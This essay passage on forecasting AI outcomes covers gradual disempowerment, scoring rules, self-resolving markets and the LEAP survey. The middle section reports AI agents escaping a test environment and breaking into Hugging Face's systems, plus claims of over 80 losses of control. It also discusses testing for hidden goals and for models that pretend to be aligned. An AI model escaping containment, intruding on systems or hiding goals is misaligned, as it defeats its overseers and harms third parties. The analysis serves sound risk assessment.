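In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes the problem worse. People who lose jobs or influence may organise and resist, which could slow the process, reverse it or send it in another direction. He doesn't expect this to be peaceful. He thinks that just expecting very advanced AI could cause major disruption before such AI arrives. Resistance is therefore evidence that people still have some influence, but not that things will end well.

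A slow problem should give people more time to respond, which *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* cites as a reason to deal with it later. That works only if people recognise the problem while they can still reverse it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both their influence and any realistic way of regaining it. Two societies could score equally badly on every measure of present influence even though only one of them can recover.

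### One breach, three readings

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI strengthened its security, published a technical report and paused some of its training for two weeks. Kapko (2026) reports in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* that Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry and called decisions by OpenAI's leaders "reckless". On 20 September, another agent got around its restrictions, and OpenAI paused more work on its most capable models. Later that month, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary, legally non-binding accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

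California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in October and sued it on 16 November. He wants a court to make the company change its practices, pay penalties and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that no court had ruled on these claims.

One conclusion people can draw from the breach and the response is that the systems are unsafe. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and another agent escaped even after OpenAI had improved its security. But the main model in the July breach was an internal research model with reduced safeguards, which limits what the breach shows about models in ordinary use. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Attorney General Bonta rejects the image of AI running amok and blames a company culture that put growth before safety.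 If he is right, better management could prevent much of the danger, which would make the breach weaker evidence that alignment is hard.

The second conclusion is that warnings prompt action. OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot", and developers, politicians and prosecutors responded within months. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI has since started a pilot programme to let Apollo Research, METR and two other organisations examine its experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo will look for signs that models are sabotaging work or hiding bad behaviour. Such outside access could provide better evidence than a company's own assurances.

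The third conclusion is that the response was too weak. Apollo can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* describes California's claim that OpenAI noticed the September escape within minutes but let the training run continue for another two hours. California also claims that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 cases public. (This doesn't mean that there were 80 successful attacks, and the claims remain unproven.)

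If the figures are correct, the public knew about only a third of the cases. The published count would triple if the same number occurred next year and OpenAI disclosed them all, even though nothing had become more dangerous.

Later events could favour one conclusion over the others.

| Conclusion | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The systems are unsafe | Agents escape as often at companies with tight security, and more often as models improve |
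| Warnings work | Escapes per test fall even as models improve, and companies report every case |
| The response was too weak | Companies resume paused work without outside checks, or ignore a known weakness that leads to another breach |

The first conclusion is compatible with either the second or the third. Unsafe systems are less dangerous in a society that responds well to warnings.

How people respond to a breach may therefore be more informative than the breach itself. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20% chance of a bad long-run outcome. She thinks a breach like this was 60% likely if the outcome will be bad and 50% likely otherwise. Once a breach has happened, she thinks a strong response is 30% likely if the outcome will be bad and 60% likely otherwise.

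| What she observes | Combined likelihood ratio | Her new forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The breach alone | 1.2 | 23% |
| The breach and a strong response | 0.6 | 13% |
| The breach and a weak response | 2.1 | 34% |

A forecaster has to decide in advance what counts as a strong response. By mid-November 2026, an optimist could point to the pauses, the lawsuit and the outside inspectors, while a pessimist could point to the voluntary accord and the limits on the inspections. A court order that changed how OpenAI tests its models would be clearer evidence than any of these.

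### Evidence that does discriminate

Even when the news is ambiguous, some tests would give very different results in the situations forecasters most want to tell apart, and people could run several of them soon.

Anthropic proposed studying harmful properties by training them into small models that aren't capable enough to be dangerous. Researchers could also use these models to test interpretability methods. Suppose a method finds 90% of the planted hidden goals and raises a false alarm for 5% of models without any. A clean result would then be 9.5 times as likely for an aligned model as for one with a hidden goal (95% versus 10%).

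If a forecaster thought there was a 20% chance that a model was only pretending to be aligned, this result would lower that estimate to about 3%. If the model instead passed a test that a misaligned model would recognise as a test 90% of the time, the estimate would fall only to 19%. The interpretability result would be weaker evidence if real hidden goals are harder to find than planted ones, which is likely in more capable models.

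Tests of human oversight could be just as informative. Suppose careful overseers reject 80% of planted bad decisions and rubber-stampers reject 10%. If the decisions are independent, a rubber-stamper is about 2,600 times as likely as a careful overseer to reject exactly two out of ten. The share of decisions that AI makes provides much weaker evidence.

A government could also test whether it can take power back. It could suspend the AI systems in one department for a month and see whether officials can still do the work, or overrule an AI recommendation and check that the change takes effect. Success would be evidence that any loss of influence is still reversible. A department that couldn't function without AI would be worrying even if its services had improved.

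These tests are much better at showing who is in control today than who will be in 2080. An official who carefully checks every AI decision in 2030 could be approving them all without reading them by 2040, so someone has to keep repeating the tests.

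## Who decides which outcome came true?

Nobody can score a forecast of the long-run outcome until someone declares which outcome occurred, and no person or institution is well placed to do that. Researchers have therefore tried intersubjective resolution, which settles a question by what a panel or other forecasters say instead of by an observed fact. This can motivate people to work hard on long-range questions, but it can't show that their answers are right.

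### Judging the five worlds

Metaculus opened its question on Aaronson and Barak's five worlds in January 2024. It accepts forecasts until 30 December 2049 and resolves on 1 January 2050, so people who forecast at the start will wait about 26 years for their scores. The Manifold market that copies the question runs until 2150, when the site's moderators will settle it by their own opinions. The market's creator admits that 2050 and 2150 are both too late for anyone who bets for profit. At 2% annual interest, a dollar in 2150 is worth about 9 cents today.

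When one trader asked what the point of betting was, another answered that you might expect the perceived probability to rise. If it did, you could sell at a profit long before 2150. People who bet for that reason are predicting what other traders will think, which may have little to do with how AI turns out.

Nobody could collect a winning bet on extinction, so the pessimist would need her money in advance. Suppose a sceptic gives her $100 now, and she repays $111 plus interest if humanity is still alive in 2050. She breaks even if the chance of extinction is 10%, since 90% of $111 is about $100. But the sceptic has to trust her to repay the money decades later, and she has little reason to save for it.

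The judge's values matter as much as the date. A trader might be 60% sure that AI systems will rule a rich and contented humanity, but think the moderators are equally likely to call this Singularia or AI-Dystopia. That future would then add 30 points to her probability for each. Someone who saw only those figures might not realize that half of her uncertainty is about who will be judging rather than what will happen.

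The creator of the market *Which AI future will we get?* plans to use its odds as a guide to resolving it, and to depart from them if they seem mistaken or manipulated. In a borderline case, the market may resolve to a mixture of outcomes. If that were 70% Futurama and 30% AI-Dystopia, a share in Futurama would pay 70 cents on the dollar. The creator is open about the rule's limits, but the rule is partly circular because the final odds help determine the outcome traders are supposed to predict.

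One trader joked that if AI-Dystopia came about, the market would be forced to resolve as Singularia. The difficulty is real, because a government or AI system that had locked in its power could also choose who judges the outcome.

### Paying forecasters to predict each other

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to reward forecasters without waiting for the answer. Organisers recruit people with strong forecasting records and divide them into separate teams. Each person predicts the median forecast of the other team, and the closest predictions earn the largest prizes. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if everyone expects everyone else to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to settle on.

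Karger and colleagues show why that expectation is essential with an example in which Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after careful modelling. Each result is stable, because anyone who changed their answer alone would lose the prize. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the careful work, and that careful work leads to 500 million, they have to do it too.

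Forecasters could still cheat by agreeing on answers with a friend in the other team, so the organisers need to keep team membership secret. A forecaster might also ignore a useful article because she doubts the other team has seen it. Large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 opponents has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%.

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested the method on ten questions about the end of that month, such as the price of oil and the number of COVID-19 cases in India. They randomly divided 1,284 people from an online survey site into three groups, each with five prizes of $100. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions. The table shows each group's median error in standard deviations, measured from the average of the group with no incentive to be accurate. Lower numbers are better.

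| Group | Who won the prizes | Error of the middle estimate | Error of the full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| No accuracy incentive | Random participants | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | Those closest to a panel of superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Brier scoring | Those closest to the real results | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | Those closest to the real results | −0.87 | −0.82 |

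Reciprocal scoring did as well as ordinary scoring on the main measure, the middle estimate. It did slightly worse on the second measure, but still better than no incentive. This is good evidence that people will work for a prize even when they have to predict someone else's forecast.

The experiment is weaker evidence about forecasts for 2100. Its superforecasters were competing to predict results less than four weeks away, and they had a record of doing that well. No panel has such a record on the fate of humanity, and if both teams earn money only for predicting each other's forecasts, those forecasts don't have to be accurate.

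One advantage of reciprocal scoring over waiting for the outcome is that organisers can use it to ask about the effects of policies, including policies that nobody adopts. Ordinary conditional forecasts can mislead about these effects. Governments are more likely to require masks when many people are dying, so forecasters may expect more deaths in a future with a mask rule even if they think masks save lives. Similarly, strict AI rules might be most likely after a serious accident. Karger and colleagues avoid this problem by asking what would happen if a government introduced the policy immediately and everything else stayed the same.

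### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market that uses its own last forecast as the answer. People give their forecasts one at a time, and each sees all the earlier ones. After every forecast there is a small chance that the market closes. The last few people receive a flat fee. Everyone else earns or loses money according to whether they moved the forecast towards the final one:

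payment = *r* ln(*q*/*q*₀) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *q*₀))

where *q*₀ is the forecast before hers, *q* is hers and *r* is the final one. If she raises the forecast from 20% to 30% and the market closes at 40%, she earns 0.08. If it closes at 10%, she loses 0.08. Repeating the previous forecast always earns nothing.

The organisers can set the chance that the market closes after each forecast to suit the number of people they want. To score 20 forecasts on average and pay a flat fee for the last five, they would set it at 1 in 25. Forecasters don't know in advance whether they will be among the last five.

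The final forecaster has seen more than anyone else, so her forecast is a reasonable substitute for the truth. But an earlier forecaster may be tempted to exaggerate, because her own report influences the later ones and the rule pays most when people agree on something with confidence. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is her best policy under certain conditions:

- Everyone starts from the same beliefs, updates by Bayes' rule, and knows that the others do too.
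- Everyone has some private information, and one person's errors are unrelated to another's.
- Enough people forecast after her to drown out her influence.
- The others are honest.

The number of later forecasts needed depends on how much each person knows. Suppose everyone has a private clue that is right 70% of the time. By the formula in the paper, 45 later forecasts guarantee that the final forecast a forecaster expects is within one percentage point of her honest belief, whatever she reports. If the clues are right only 60% of the time, the guarantee requires 149 later forecasts.

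These conditions fit the outcome of transformative AI badly. Forecasters start from very different beliefs, as months of argument in the existential-risk tournament showed. They also read many of the same papers, so their private clues are probably weak and their errors are probably related. The proof might still be a useful guide to a market that only roughly meets the conditions, but Srinivasan and colleagues leave that question to future experiments.

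### Agreement and shared error

Both methods reward people for agreeing with other forecasters, so they can preserve a shared mistake. Suppose a widely read report has convinced both teams in a reciprocal-scoring tournament that the risk of catastrophe is 20%, but the report has a flaw, and the evidence supports only 5%. Everyone who predicts 20% wins a prize. A forecaster who finds the flaw, but doubts that the other team has found it, should also predict 20% if she wants the prize. If she cares about the truth exactly as much as the prize, her best compromise is the midpoint, 12.5%.

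A self-resolving market gives her a better chance, because later forecasters can see her report and may follow it. But if nobody finds the flaw, the market closes at 20% and everyone's payment depends on the error.

A second study by Karger and colleagues shows that agreement among forecasters can be a poor guide to their accuracy. In the summer of 2020, two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters spent two weeks predicting American deaths from COVID-19, with and without 13 policies or combinations of policies. The teams never communicated, yet they ranked the policies in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.83, where 1 is a perfect match).

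Their forecasts of total deaths were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. The median forecast for 2021 was about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Reciprocal scoring may not have caused these errors, since there was no comparison group and other experts' projections for 2020 were similar. The two teams agreed closely, so comparing their forecasts would not have revealed that both were wrong.

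Most of the forecasters did seem to be honest. Of the 19 who completed an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, and put the typical difference at about 15%.

What forecasters are asked to predict also matters when groups disagree. A participant in the existential-risk tournament who put the chance of extinction from AI at 20% could still have perfectly predicted the median forecasts of the superforecasters and the experts, which were much lower. Her answers would have shown that she understood the two groups, but not which of them was right.

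In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger and colleagues call these methods a "silver standard" and advise treating them warily. They would trust the methods only where they reduce noise or bias, or help to predict observable outcomes. They suggest pairing every long-range question with a reciprocal one, which asks forecasters to predict their peers' answers, so that forecasters learn within days how well they understand their peers. This feedback is useful, but over time it may improve forecasters' predictions of their peers without improving their predictions about AI.

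### What LEAP asked about 2030

A future panel can also judge which outcome came true. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey used this approach in its first wave. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it writes prize-worthy novels, finds new cures for cancer and does years of research in days or weeks.

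The survey then asked what percentage of LEAP's panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. On average, the experts expected 28% of panelists to choose slow and 23% to choose rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate. But the first version of the report said the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress.

Expecting 20% of panelists to choose "rapid" is different from giving rapid progress a 20% chance. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that most panelists will choose "moderate". She knows that experts rarely agree, so she expects 25% of them to choose "slow", 55% "moderate" and 20% "rapid". She still thinks there is at most a 10% chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid".

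Three people could all answer 20% while holding completely different beliefs about AI:

| Forecaster | Her chance of rapid progress | Share choosing "rapid" if it happens | Share choosing "rapid" if it doesn't | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects a panel that often disagrees | 10% | 65% | 15% | 20% |
| Expects a panel that is unanimous and correct | 20% | 100% | 0% | 20% |
| Expects a panel that is slow to admit rapid progress | 50% | 30% | 10% | 20% |

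Only the second forecaster's answer matches her probability, which matters to anyone calculating an overall risk from LEAP's results. If the first and third forecasters both accepted the median expert's 10% risk of catastrophe under rapid progress, such progress would add 1 percentage point to the first's overall risk and 5 points to the third's.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (Bouchard, 2025) compares the mistake to confusing a candidate's share of the vote with the chance of winning. A forecast that Joe Biden will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean he has a 55% chance of becoming president. By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

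The correction fixed the description, but the survey numbers can't show what participants had in mind when they answered. The question and its scenarios took up three and a half pages. titotal notes in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that one participating superforecaster later admitted misreading it, and suspects that many others did too. If most participants gave their own probability of rapid progress, the original description may have been closer to what they meant.

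Even a forecaster who fully understood the question would have needed to know how the institute would score her answer. Suppose she sees a 20% chance of rapid progress, and expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. The institute scores answers by squared error, so her best answer is the average of those two shares weighted by their probabilities, 24%. If it scored them by absolute error, her best answer would be the more likely share, 10%.

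The institute's researchers asked about a panel because people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, which would make a direct question hard to score. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, also gave the example of a stubborn panelist, Bob, who will say "rapid" whatever happens. If the institute asks Bob what his colleagues will say, it gets a forecast it can check. Karger added that the report's main findings each rest on several pieces of evidence, and titotal accepts that the error doesn't undermine the rest of the survey.

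titotal suggests asking separately for the chance of rapid progress, the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common answer, and the share who would choose it if progress really were rapid. The institute could score the second forecast in 2030, while the first would show what the expert believes about AI. In its spring 2026 wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for timelines for a rapid-progress scenario, which is closer to what most readers want to know.

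### Was the slow scenario slow?

Bouchard originally objected to the scenarios themselves. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and can plan and book a week's family holiday. Household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Bouchard considered this close to AGI, and complained that participants couldn't choose "none of these". Calling such a future slow might also lead people to expect more progress than they otherwise would.

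One of the report's authors replied that the question asked for the best match, so anyone who expected less progress could still choose "slow". Other questions in the survey allowed for very little progress, and adding scenarios would have lengthened an already long survey. Some participants even thought the slow scenario had already happened.

The reply explains how to answer, but the wording may still affect the answers. To test this, the institute would have to give different wordings to different people. A panelist who chose "slow" in 2030 could mean either that AI had become a capable assistant or that it had barely improved. The programming part of the scenario looks less ambitious now than in 2025, given METR's results on 12-hour software tasks, but those results don't show that the household robots will arrive by 2030.

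### Writing a question that someone can settle

A question about the outcome of transformative AI, such as whether people will still control AI in 2080, needs a judge, a date, criteria, and a rule for futures that fit none of the categories.

The researchers can't name the judges yet, but they can say how to choose them. For example, the science academies of five countries could each appoint one panelist. The judges should report what they observe and let readers decide whether the outcome is good. Since a future government or AI system might control the panel, the researchers could also ask for a verdict every ten years, so that at least some verdicts come from judges who can speak freely.

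The date has to be precise too. "By 2080" would include a loss of control in 2060 that people reversed in 2065, but "on 1 January 2080" would not. The researchers should also say how they will treat the question if nobody has built transformative AI by then. They could annul it or count that future as a separate category.

The judges' criteria could include whether a human institution has shut down one of the ten most powerful AI systems within the past year, against that system's recommendation. They would need a separate answer for a future in which no institution had tried. Question writers who rely on published data should also specify what to do if the data disappear. Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?* copies a LEAP question that relies on a study by the St. Louis Fed. If no new edition appears, a panel appointed by the Forecasting Research Institute can choose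 a similar study.

Some futures will still fit none of the categories, and the rule for them can change the forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance to "people are in control", 30% to "AI is in control", and 20% to people and AI merging so completely that the distinction makes no sense. If the judges must choose the closest category and she expects them to choose "people", she should forecast 70% for "people". If the question has an "other" category, she should forecast 50%. If the judges cancel the question in such cases, she should forecast 62.5%, which is 50% divided by the remaining 80%.

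It also helps to ask each forecaster for both the chance that people will have lost control by 2080 and the chance that the panel will say so. If she answers 30% and 10%, she thinks there is at least a 20% chance that people will lose control and the panel will fail to report it.
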